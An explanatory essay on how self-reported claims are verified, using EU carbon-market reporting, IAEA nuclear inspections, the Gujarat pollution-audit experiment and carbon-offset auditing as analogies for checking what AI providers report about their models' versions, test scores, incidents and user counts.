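# Verifying the safety and usage claims that AI providers report about themselves

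## What AI providers report about themselves, and how a report can be checked

AI providers, the companies that develop AI models or serve them to users, publish information about their own products. Their documentation names the model version that answers a customer's requests. Their launch announcements give test scores, such as the share of a set of programming problems that the model solved. Their safety reports may count the incidents in a given period, and their press releases give the number of weekly users.

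Different people depend on different claims that AI providers make. A hospital that tested a model on its own records needs the same version to be running a month later. Buyers compare test scores when they choose a product, and governments use some of the same scores as evidence of how dangerous a model could be. Insurers and regulators want incident counts to judge how often things go wrong. User numbers matter to investors, and to officials deciding how much attention a product deserves. Most of these people have to take the provider's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, notes that most outside assessments draw on public information and public products. A company that does open its records can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of the assessment.

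They also distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. Verifying a test score therefore does not show that the test was a good one.

### One factory's year

Environmental regulators have faced the same problem of checking self-reported claims for decades. They use monitoring (or measurement), reporting and verification (MRV), in which a party measures and reports its own conduct and others check the report. The practice predates the term, and *Reflections on MRV in an Era of Climate Policy Sluggishness* (Gillenwater, 2014) traces the term's rise partly to an embarrassment in the European Union's carbon market. In the market's first phase, from 2005 to 2007, carelessness about baseline data led to an oversupply of emission allowances, and the price collapsed.

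That market, the EU Emissions Trading System, now runs one of the most detailed MRV regimes in existence. Take a factory that burns coal. Before the year starts, the regulator approves its monitoring plan, which fixes what the factory will measure and how. For most fuel-burning plants the method is a multiplication, which the European Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022) sets out:

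emissions = fuel quantity × net calorific value × emission factor × oxidation factor

The calorific value is the energy in a tonne of fuel, the emission factor is the carbon dioxide per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns. Suppose the factory burns 40,000 tonnes of coal at 25 gigajoules per tonne, with an emission factor of 0.1 tonnes per gigajoule and an oxidation factor of 98%. Multiplying these figures gives emissions of 98,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some plants continuously measure the gas in the chimney instead of calculating emissions. Dünnenberger, Astrera and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* that calculation is cheaper but only as reliable as the numbers used.

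According to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, the factory must submit a verified report by 31 March of the following year and hand over one allowance for every tonne by 30 September. If it falls short, it pays an inflation-adjusted €100 for each tonne without an allowance and is publicly named. The factory therefore saves the price of an allowance for every tonne it doesn't report.

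Before submitting its report, the factory hires an accredited verifier, who visits the site, traces figures from the annual total back to the original meter readings, and redoes the arithmetic. Auditors call the supplier of the data the first party, its user the second party, and the verifier the third party. The EU requires "reasonable assurance", meaning that the verifier tests the data in detail and then states that the report is free from material misstatement. Voluntary carbon markets often accept "limited assurance", where the verifier does less work and says only that it noticed nothing wrong.

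The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), which governs verifiers, sets the threshold for a "material" error at 5% of reported emissions for most plants and 2% for the largest. Suppose our factory used an emission factor of 0.096 when the true one was 0.1. It would report 94,080 tonnes, which is too low by 3,920 tonnes, or about 4.2% of the reported total. If the verifier finds the error, the factory has to correct it whatever its size, and the verifier may treat even a small uncorrected error as material if the circumstances look bad. But verifiers take the threshold into account when they decide how much data to sample, so they can easily miss a steady understatement of 4%.

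### Four ways a report misleads

The simplest way to misreport is to give a false figure. A factory might burn 40,000 tonnes of coal and report 36,000, or an AI provider might announce more weekly users than its servers counted.

A selected figure is true but unrepresentative. If a provider runs a test twenty times and publishes only the best score, a customer who takes it for the typical score will expect too much of the model. The customer can correct this by asking for the results of all twenty runs, but only if they know about the other runs.

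Gaming happens during the measurement, before anything is reported. For example, a factory burns its cleanest coal on the days when a laboratory takes samples, or an AI provider trains its model on questions close to those in the test. The paperwork is then accurate, and a verifier who traces the reported figure back to its source will find nothing wrong. To detect gaming, someone has to measure again at a time, or with questions, that the factory or provider did not expect.

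When a provider leaves something out of its report, a checker has no figure to examine. Staff may not have logged some incidents, or may have logged them under another heading, just as a factory may have a second boiler that is missing from its monitoring plan.

EU law defines a misstatement as an "omission, misrepresentation or error" in the reported data. That definition fits false figures, selected figures and omissions reasonably well, but it fits gaming poorly because the reported data match the instrument's readings.

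### Correct and complete

A report is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. Before the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors verified the material Iraq had declared but missed a weapons program it had not declared.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the declarations through a system it calls safeguards. The system works much like financial accounting: operators keep records of their stocks, the state reports them, and inspectors count and measure the material to see whether it is there. The IAEA Bulletin (1999) conceded that the traditional system "tacitly assumed" that states had declared everything.

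Iraq had not declared all of its nuclear work. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) described the Al Tuwaitha research centre, where Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. Inspectors visited those, but Iraq was separating plutonium and testing equipment for enriching uranium in other buildings on the site that they never entered. It was also building production plants elsewhere in the country. Its declarations were often accurate. For instance, Iraq properly accounted for the uranium ore concentrate it had bought from Niger and Portugal, while producing more than 100 tons of its own that the agency knew nothing about. Its agreement did not require it to report ore concentrate made at home, or to notify the agency of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there.

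Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War, when a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors far wider powers. Governments gave the inspectors intelligence about suspect sites and where Iraq was hiding equipment and documents. The inspectors also wiped surfaces and analysed the dust particle by particle, which can reveal nuclear work that took place nearby.

Completeness is harder to test than correctness because nobody can list everything a declaration leaves out. An inspector can check what is declared line by line, but has to search for omissions, and a search requires both a reason to look somewhere and permission to go there. Before 1991 the agency had little of either. Inspectors on routine visits went to agreed points inside declared facilities. A "special inspection" elsewhere required a compelling case, and the evidence for one would usually have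 been in places inspectors could not enter. At least one government already suspected the enrichment plant at Al Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubted that the agency could have acted even if it had been told.

In 1997 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept it report on their nuclear research, equipment manufacturing and exports, and they open every building on a nuclear site to inspectors at short notice. Inspectors may also take environmental samples in more places. With this access the agency can work towards its "broader conclusion" that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered in June 2026, reported that 75 states had a broader conclusion and that another 63 with both agreements in force were still being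 evaluated. Some of the 63 had only just joined, and in Ukraine the war kept inspectors from material that the government had declared, so a pending evaluation does not necessarily mean that a state is under suspicion. Confirming that a state's declarations are complete can take years even when the state cooperates.

An incident count from an AI provider has the same weakness as Iraq's declaration. An outsider could confirm every incident on the list and still not know whether the provider had left any out.

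### Signs of bias

Self-reporting bias is a systematic gap between what a party reports about itself and what an independent measurement finds, in the party's favour. Honest errors, by contrast, can favour the party or count against it. Outsiders can look for traces of the bias without proving that anyone lied.

The most direct is an average gap. Someone independent measures the same things as the reporting parties, and the comparison is

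gap = mean of (reported value − independent value) ÷ standard deviation of the independent values

Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values usually spread, puts the gap on a common scale, so that an analyst can compare dust from chimneys with chemicals in waste water. Here is an invented example, with five factories and a legal limit of 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air:

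| Factory | Independent reading | Reported reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| B | 140 | 139 | −1 |
| C | 160 | 147 | −13 |
| D | 180 | 148 | −32 |
| E | 180 | 146 | −34 |
| Mean | 160 | 144 | −16 |

The standard deviation of the independent readings is 20, so the gap is −16 ÷ 20 = −0.8. On average, the factories reported dust levels 0.8 standard deviations below the independent readings. A negative gap favours the reporting party for pollution, as a positive gap does for a test score or a user count. Five factories are too few for a firm conclusion, since the average difference has a standard error of about 7. The comparison also requires both readings to measure the same thing at about the same time, and the independent instrument to be accurate.

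Another sign of false reporting in the example is that the three factories that break the limit all reported readings between 146 and 148, just inside it. Factories A and B, which comply, reported the truth or nearly so. Reports that bunch just inside a limit suggest that someone chose the numbers to fit it, and auditors' reports on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat showed this pattern. An analyst can spot bunching from the reports alone, but it is weaker evidence than a reading from a second instrument, because a careful factory may run its filters just hard enough to comply and honestly report a similar number.

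When two records of the same thing already exist, a verifier can check whether they disagree. For example, when one plant pipes carbon dioxide to another and both measure the flow, the European Commission tells the verifier to check whether the uncertainty of the meters can explain any difference. If it can, both plants must report the average. Otherwise, the verifier checks how the plants adjusted the figures, whether the adjustments were cautious, and whether the regulator agreed. A disagreement shows that at least one record is wrong, but not which one. Agreement is reassuring only if the records have separate origins, because two spreadsheets that copy readings from the same faulty meter will match.

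### Verifiers and cross-checks

A verifier usually reads the reporting party's own evidence. The EU rules require "clear and objective evidence from the operator", and the factory supplies most of what the verifier examines, including the permit, the monitoring plan, a description of how data move through the company, and the factory's own assessment of what could go wrong. A competent verifier will catch arithmetic slips, missing months and figures that do not follow from their sources, but a consistent set of false records is much harder to catch by reading this evidence.

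A cross-check uses evidence that the reporting party did not produce or does not control. Airlines in the EU emissions trading system must report the emissions of every flight it covers, and an airline could save money by leaving some out. The verifier therefore compares the airline's list with air traffic data, including data from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, which records flights for its own purposes. The same person can both review the airline's own records and cross-check them against outside data, and under the EU rules often does. A cross-check can only cover what the outside record covers. Traffic data can establish which flights took place, but to check how much fuel they burned, the verifier mostly relies on the airline's documents and compares consumption with purchases.

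North Korea's first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, shows how much a good cross-check can reveal about a self-report. The government said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in a single run of its reprocessing plant. Swipe samples from inside the plant pointed to several runs. American satellite images then showed two undeclared structures nearby that looked like disguised waste stores. North Korea refused access to them, so the agency could not establish the true quantity by inspecting them, but it knew the declaration was unreliable.

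### Three questions about any checking regime

How much a checked report can be trusted depends on who chooses and pays the verifier, what the verifier is allowed to see, and what evidence exists outside the provider's control.

In the EU carbon market, each factory chooses and pays the verifier that checks its emissions report. Ireland's environmental regulator, the EPA, tells plants in *Stationary Operators* to contact their "chosen accredited verifier". Accreditation bodies supervise the verifiers, and regulators also make spot checks, but a verifier who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Gillenwater saw similar conflicts of interest in the UN's carbon offset scheme from the beginning, and argued that verifiers should work for regulators instead. When an AI company gives outside assessors access to non-public information, it typically does so under an individually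 negotiated contract whose terms the public rarely sees. This is one reason for the current proposals for formal AI audits.

Verifiers can vouch only for what they can examine. An EU verifier may enter the site and must receive all relevant information. The inspectors at Al Tuwaitha saw three facilities and could vouch only for those, though much of the world took their work as assurance about Iraq as a whole. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of AI companies have access to, among other things, the inner workings of models, the records of how the company trained and governed them, and the staff.

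AI providers' claims differ most in how much outside evidence exists to check them. Outsiders can examine claims about versions and scores to some extent, because anyone with an account can compare a model's answers over time or rerun a public test. Journalists, courts or the people harmed learn about some incidents. Weekly user counts come from the provider's own logs, and few outside records cover the same usage.

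## Factory pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

In 2009 and 2010, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to test how much it matters that factories choose and pay their own auditors. They changed this arrangement for some factories, left it in place for others, and compared both sets of audits with independent readings. They reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that auditors hired by the factories routinely understated pollution. Most of the understatement disappeared once someone else chose the auditors, paid them and rechecked their readings.

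### The market for audits

Gujarat had about 5% of India's population, 19% of its registered manufacturing output and three of its five most polluted rivers. Inspections by the state pollution board had not kept factories within legal limits, so in 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times a year, for about a day each time, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the board.

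On paper the system had strong safeguards. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the board recertified teams every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for at most three years in a row. The board could revoke the certification of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports and void that auditor's reports on other factories. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

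But factories still hired and paid their auditors, and the prices suggest that many were not paying for a proper audit. Auditors and factories told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Factories that disclosed their payments reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. In a report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the economists used the board's sampling charges to estimate that a proper audit cost between 20,000 and 40,000 rupees. Textile plants, which made up most of the sample, were at the top of that range. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported. Many of the auditors with the best reputations said they had cut back or closed their auditing business because they could not produce accurate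 reports at a profit.

The board thought the reports too unreliable to act on, and its review of them was mostly a formality. Manufacturers then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never did anything with them, but lost in 2010. A Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016) quotes the High Court's order that the audit data should not "collect dust in the archives of the office".

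### The design

The economists started with 633 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that seemed likely to need an audit. They randomly assigned half of them to a reformed system. They then collected more detailed information and dropped the factories that did not need an audit, using the same criteria in both groups. This left 473 factories, 233 under the reformed system and 240 under the old one. Because the assignment was random, the two groups were similar at the start, so a large difference between them later is probably due to the reform.

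Under the reformed system, each factory had to use an auditor chosen at random. A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. The fee covered the cost of measuring pollution at an average factory and left a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' visits by going to the factory without notice and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Half of the back-checks took place within ten days of the audit. The auditors knew the 20% rate but not which visits the colleges would recheck.

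In the second year the economists also tied the fee to accuracy. They calculated the gap between each auditor's readings and the back-checks for each pollutant, as in the five-factory example above, and combined the gaps into one score per auditor. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

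To measure bias under the old system, the economists needed independent readings that the auditors did not expect. Near the end of the second year, they had the same colleges take readings at factories that still hired their own auditors. Nobody had told those auditors that a back-check was possible, and the results affected neither the auditors' pay nor the board's treatment of the factory. The sample was not purely random, because the economists gave priority to factories whose auditors also worked under the reformed system.

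### What the back-checks found

The clearest evidence comes from dust in boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories complied, and 73% of their readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, only 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

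Unlike the auditors' readings, the back-check readings did not bunch below the limit. They would have if the bunching had come from factories that cleaned up just enough to comply, or from a limit that most factories could just meet. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors reported, so audits made some clean factories look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring, whatever the true level.

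The pattern held across the eight air and water pollutants that the economists compared:

| Auditors' readings compared with back-checks | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Extra readings reported as within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Extra readings reported just below the limit | 27 percentage points | 9 percentage points |

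Auditors reported roughly 85% of readings as compliant, while the colleges found that 56% were, a difference of 29 points. The reform cut this false compliance by about 80%.

A gap of 0.3 standard deviations is large here because pollution varied widely between factories. One of the water measures, biochemical oxygen demand, indicates how much oxygen the waste will use up in a river. Among factories whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, the standard deviation of this measure was 203 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. An understatement of 0.3 standard deviations would therefore be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the limit.

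Factories could have caused some of the gap. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters harder that day, while the back-checkers came without warning. Even an honest auditor would then have reported less pollution than the back-check found. But factories under the reformed system had at least as much reason to do this, and the gap there was much smaller. Together with the low prices and the bunching, this makes invented readings the more likely explanation for most of the gap.

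J-PAL, a research network based at MIT to which all four economists belong, describes the reports under the reformed system as "statistically equal to the truth" by the end. This means that the remaining average gap was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size, not that every auditor had become honest. Auditors in the reformed system still put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

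### The same auditors under two systems

Auditors volunteered for the reform, so it could have worked by attracting the more honest ones, who were perhaps keener to join a scheme that paid for real measurements. If so, a regulator who extended the scheme to every factory would get weaker results, because the less honest auditors would have to take part too.

The economists could test whether the reform had merely selected honest firms because, in the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms audited some factories under the reformed system and others that had hired them directly. The test uses auditor fixed effects, a statistical method that gives each audit firm its own baseline and compares only audits by the same firm. If selection explained the whole effect, each firm would report the same way in both systems, and the effect would disappear in this comparison.

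Auditors were 15 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed system. The difference persisted within the same audit firm, at 18 points. Auditors also reported higher pollution levels under the reformed system, by 0.10 standard deviations overall and 0.13 within the same audit firm. Dirtier factories are unlikely to explain these differences, because the experiment assigned factories at random and those under the reformed system later turned out to be cleaner.

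The within-firm comparison also makes it unlikely that auditors became more honest simply because they had more money or knew researchers were watching, since either would have affected a firm's work for all its clients. The evidence is weaker when audit readings are compared directly with back-checks, which the economists could do for far fewer readings. Within firms, the reform narrowed the gap between the two by 0.15 standard deviations, but an effect of that size could arise by chance about 12% of the time even if the reform had no effect.

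Some earlier research had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial even if they try, and the same worry applies to auditors of carbon offsets. In Gujarat, at least, changing the auditors' incentives was enough to change what most of them reported.

### The odds of a back-check

An auditor who invents the readings from a single visit has an 80% chance of escaping a back-check when the rate is 20%. An auditor who does it regularly has much worse odds. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, then over ten visits

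chance of at least one back-check = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The same calculation gives the chance for other numbers of visits, and for a lower rate of 5%:

| Visits with false readings | 5% back-check rate | 20% back-check rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 45 | 90% | over 99.9% |

The last row covers one team's full year of work, three visits to each of 15 factories. Even at a 5% rate, a team that never took real measurements would probably have at least one visit checked.

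These figures count visits rather than readings. A back-checker measures all the pollutants at once, so ten false readings from one visit have only a 20% chance of being caught. The figures also assume that a back-check always exposes a false reading, but pollution changes from day to day, so even an honest auditor's reading can differ from one taken ten days later. If a back-check exposed false readings only half the time, the chance of detection over ten visits would fall from 89% to 65%. The economists' pay formula dealt with this by combining many readings, so that random differences tended to cancel out but a steady bias remained.

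The risk of being caught deters auditors from misreporting only if they stand to lose something. In the first year, the economists announced no penalty, although auditors may have feared losing their place in the scheme or their certification. In the second year, the least accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees less per audit than the most accurate.

Duflo and colleagues advised against making back-checks very rare and the penalty very large, although in theory this could save a regulator money. The law restricts which penalties the board can impose, and when an auditor's fate depends on only a few back-checks, bribing the back-checker becomes easier and more valuable.

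### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at the factories in both groups. They included factories that had never filed an audit, because the worst polluters might have avoided filing. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system.

Most of the improvement was in waste water, where pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. Air pollution differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says that factories cut emissions of "air and water pollutants by 28 percent", but the experiment gives little support for the claim about air. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

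Average pollution fell without much change in compliance because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, and many of them remained over the limit. They probably cut the most because accurate audits put them at the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the board's inspectors found a factory polluting at up to one and a half times a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in over 70% of cases when a factory was at more than ten times the limit.

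The estimate of 0.21 standard deviations depends partly on several extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine, since those factories had a record of violations and their other samples were far above average. The reform probably reduced pollution, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the improvement in the audits.

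The reform also did little about missing reports. In both years, about 30% of factories under the reformed system filed no audit, which was not significantly different from the share under the old system. Some were exempt or had closed, and others risked a penalty. Back-checks can expose false readings only in the reports that factories file.

In a companion experiment, the economists tested whether the board could get the same result by inspecting more often. They raised average inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 per factory each year. The board issued more than twice as many citations to the factories with extra inspections, but it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as cutting off utilities. In the preliminary results, pollution was about 0.1 standard deviations lower at these factories, a difference that was not statistically significant. That estimate is too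 imprecise to show that better audits work better than extra inspections.

### One package, and a cheap second measurement

The economists tested random assignment, the flat fee, back-checks and accuracy pay together. They had too few factories to test each one separately, so a regulator cannot learn from the experiment which parts are necessary.

The economists argued that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If factories still chose who audited them, auditors known for leniency would win business even with occasional back-checks. If there were no back-checks, auditors could easily pocket a higher fee without doing the work, or share it with the client. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the reformed system paid about 21,000 rupees more per audit than factories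 did, while the economists estimated that actually doing the work cost an extra 26,000.

There is some evidence on individual parts of the reform. Under the reformed system, the pollution levels that auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. The back-checks also seem to have had an effect. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a factory under the old system reported more accurately at other factories under that system, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

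The experiment also lasted only two years, and the economists acknowledge that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude given more time. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks had some independence because they never audited the kind of factory in the experiment, but nobody checked their work.

The method also works only if an outsider can repeat the measurement. A factory that dumps untreated waste in March will probably still be dumping it ten days later, so a second water sample can check the first, and this back-checking cost only about $180 per factory per year. An AI provider's count of last year's incidents can't be checked this way, because the events are over.

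### Evidence from other markets

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers appeared to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. Both studies fit the Gujarat result, but neither randomised who paid, so other differences between the agencies or teams could have contributed.

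Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) studied hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires and found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. This supports the argument that Gujarat's higher fee would have done little without back-checks.

In other markets, reputation may give auditors some reason to be accurate. In a separate paper, the Gujarat economists found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system. An audit market with a few large firms might reward accuracy more strongly, but the failures of American financial auditing and credit rating suggest that reputation is not enough without supervision.

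Randomly assigning auditors every year would also be inefficient where they need a long time to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. Proposals to assign auditors to AI companies face the same problem.

### Gujarat after the experiment

The board's leaders approved changes to the audit system in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Under the new rules, each factory gets a randomly chosen auditor and pays a fixed fee, and academic experts recheck the auditors' work. J-PAL reports that software assigned the auditors across the state from March 2015, so that neither auditors nor officials could influence who audited whom.

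Gujarat's new rules differ from the experiment's. Factories pay the fee themselves, and neither organisation lists paying auditors for accuracy among the changes. In J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, Duflo said the state was implementing "key components" of the system. Neither organisation gives figures for audit accuracy since 2015, so their accounts don't show whether the improvement lasted.

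Gujarat was also an unusually favourable place for reform. 3ie cites the court's long involvement, citizens' protests, and broad agreement among industry, auditors and the board that the old system was not working.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) made random assignment part of national policy. Its Environment Audit Rules require "a random assignment method" for matching auditors to projects. The rules forbid auditors to have a financial interest in the project they audit and leave fees to later guidelines. They also include audits assigned by the project's owner among an auditor's tasks, but do not explain how that fits with random assignment. If owners can still choose the auditor for some audits, those audits will have the same conflict of interest as before.

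## Carbon offset auditors: checking the method without checking the result

A company can offset its emissions by buying carbon credits, which pay for cuts somewhere else. Each credit should represent one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project kept out of the air or removed from it. Auditors have checked these projects since the market began about 20 years ago. The project's developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Offset auditors also have a problem that Gujarat's did not, because a credit depends on what would have happened without the project, which nobody can measure.

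### How a credit arises

The developer runs the project, for example by protecting a forest or handing out efficient cookstoves. A registry publishes the methods for calculating credits, approves auditors and issues the credits. Verra, based in Washington, is the largest registry in the voluntary market.

The developer first sets a baseline, a forecast of emissions without the project. An auditor then carries out what Verra calls validation, which determines whether the project meets the registry's rules. Once the project has run for a while, the developer measures what happened and calculates

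credits = baseline emissions − emissions with the project − deductions

Deductions account for problems such as loggers moving to the forest next door. During verification, an auditor confirms that the project achieved its stated outcomes and that the developer calculated them according to the rules. The registry then reviews the paperwork and issues the credits.

Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares of forest, and clearing a hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. To set the baseline, the developer picks a reference area nearby that has been losing 1% of its trees a year, and predicts that the project's forest would lose 1,000 hectares a year. But the reference area is close to a road and the project is not. Without protection, the project's forest would really have lost 400 hectares. With protection it loses 200. Leaving deductions aside, the year's credits are:

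| | With the developer's baseline | With the true baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the project | 1,000 hectares | 400 hectares |
| Loss with the project | 200 hectares | 200 hectares |
| Avoided loss | 800 hectares | 200 hectares |
| Credits | 320,000 | 80,000 |

The developer receives four credits for every tonne it saved. An auditor could confirm the 200 hectares lost from satellite images, check the carbon content of the trees, redo the subtraction and find nothing wrong. The baseline is two and a half times too high, but the credits are four times too high because they are based on the difference between the baseline and the actual loss. If the forest would have lost 200 hectares without the project, the project would have achieved nothing and still earned 320,000 credits.

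The auditor should also check that the reference area fits the registry's rules, but those rules were loose. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four Verra methods that early forest projects used. Two required the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation to be within 10% of the range in the project area. A third allowed 20%, and the fourth set no such limit.

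### Forests compared with matched controls

Researchers can estimate the true baseline afterwards by measuring deforestation in similar, unprotected forest instead of relying on the developer's forecast. In matching, they pair each small plot inside the project with an unprotected plot of similar altitude, remoteness and tree cover, then compare how much forest is lost in each. In the synthetic control method, they combine several unprotected areas so that their combined past clearing closely follows the project's.

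Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations of this kind, covering 44 forest projects. Of these, 36 lost less forest than their controls, although the difference was statistically significant for only 12. The typical project claimed about four times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. For all 44 together, the ratio was 10.7 (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few very large projects raised this figure, and without the nine that issued the most credits it was about 4. Three projects received fewer credits than they had earned.

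The reference areas explain part of the excess. Among the 17 projects that published maps, the reference areas were generally easier to reach and less forested than the project areas. For one project in Peru, travel time averaged 25.5 hours inside the project and 13.8 hours in its reference area. The developers' forecasting models probably contributed even more to the excess, though this estimate is rough because it covers only 17 projects. Developers could also choose among approved methods, and for most projects a different method or different settings could have given a more credible figure. Two developers could therefore follow the rules and claim very different numbers of credits for the same forest.

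Over-crediting also occurs outside forest projects. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 studies covering 2,346 projects and about a fifth of all credits issued. It estimated that 812 million of the 972 million credits assessed probably did not represent real reductions.

| Project type | Estimated share of credits that were real |
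|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial greenhouse gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% (assumed) |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% (assumed) |

For the last two types, the underlying studies found no statistically significant reduction. Probst and colleagues counted that as zero, which could hide a small real effect.

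The reasons differ by project type. In a randomised trial of one cookstove project in India, households that received a new stove used about as much firewood as those that did not, and 40% of the recipients also kept using their old stove. Chinese wind farms that sold credits were no less profitable than those that did not, so developers would probably have built them anyway. Some Russian chemical plants gamed the system by abruptly producing more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it, although they did destroy the gas they reported.

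The figure for any single project is much less certain than the overall finding. Two research teams evaluated the same 26 forest projects, and one estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real while the other estimated 18.5%. Their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated. The two reviews are also not fully independent, because Thales West co-authored both and both draw on his own studies of forest projects. Still, teams using different controls and satellite maps all found large over-crediting.

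### 95 projects and 21 auditors

An auditor had approved every one of these projects. Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, asked whether a few careless firms were responsible. In *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets* (2025), they looked up who had audited 95 Verra projects that the registry or peer-reviewed research had already found to be substantially over-credited. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice, or distributed cookstoves. Of the 33 auditors that Verra approved at the end of 2024, 21 had carried out at least one of the projects' 305 audits.

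The over-crediting is hard to blame on a few bad firms, because many auditors besides the worst two or three also approved over-credited projects.

The study does not show how common over-crediting is, because the researchers chose only projects already known to have the problem. Coglianese emphasised this in *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a podcast from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. Two-thirds of Verra's approved auditors had worked on at least one of the projects, but Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) misreported that figure as the share of the projects' auditors that had missed the flaws.

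The count is also weak evidence of how careful each firm was. A large firm with hundreds of clients would probably appear in a sample of 305 audits even if it rarely made mistakes. Developers paid all of these auditors, so the sample has no auditors paid another way to compare them with. It is consistent with the theory that payment by the developer causes lenient audits, but also with auditors correctly applying bad rules.

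### Money and unconscious bias

Giles and Coglianese offer two explanations for lenient audits. The first is the same economic conflict of interest as in Gujarat. An auditor that rejected most of a project's credits could expect to lose the client. In many markets someone with opposing interests would object to lenient audits, but carbon registries earn more when they issue more credits, and buyers want plenty of cheap ones.

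The second explanation is self-serving bias, the unconscious tendency to read evidence in favour of one's own side. An auditor with this bias sincerely believes the lenient conclusion. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people believe the biased assessments they give. It compared participants' public statements with private judgments that they had an incentive to make accurately. Both were biased in the same direction, which suggests that the participants believed their assessments.

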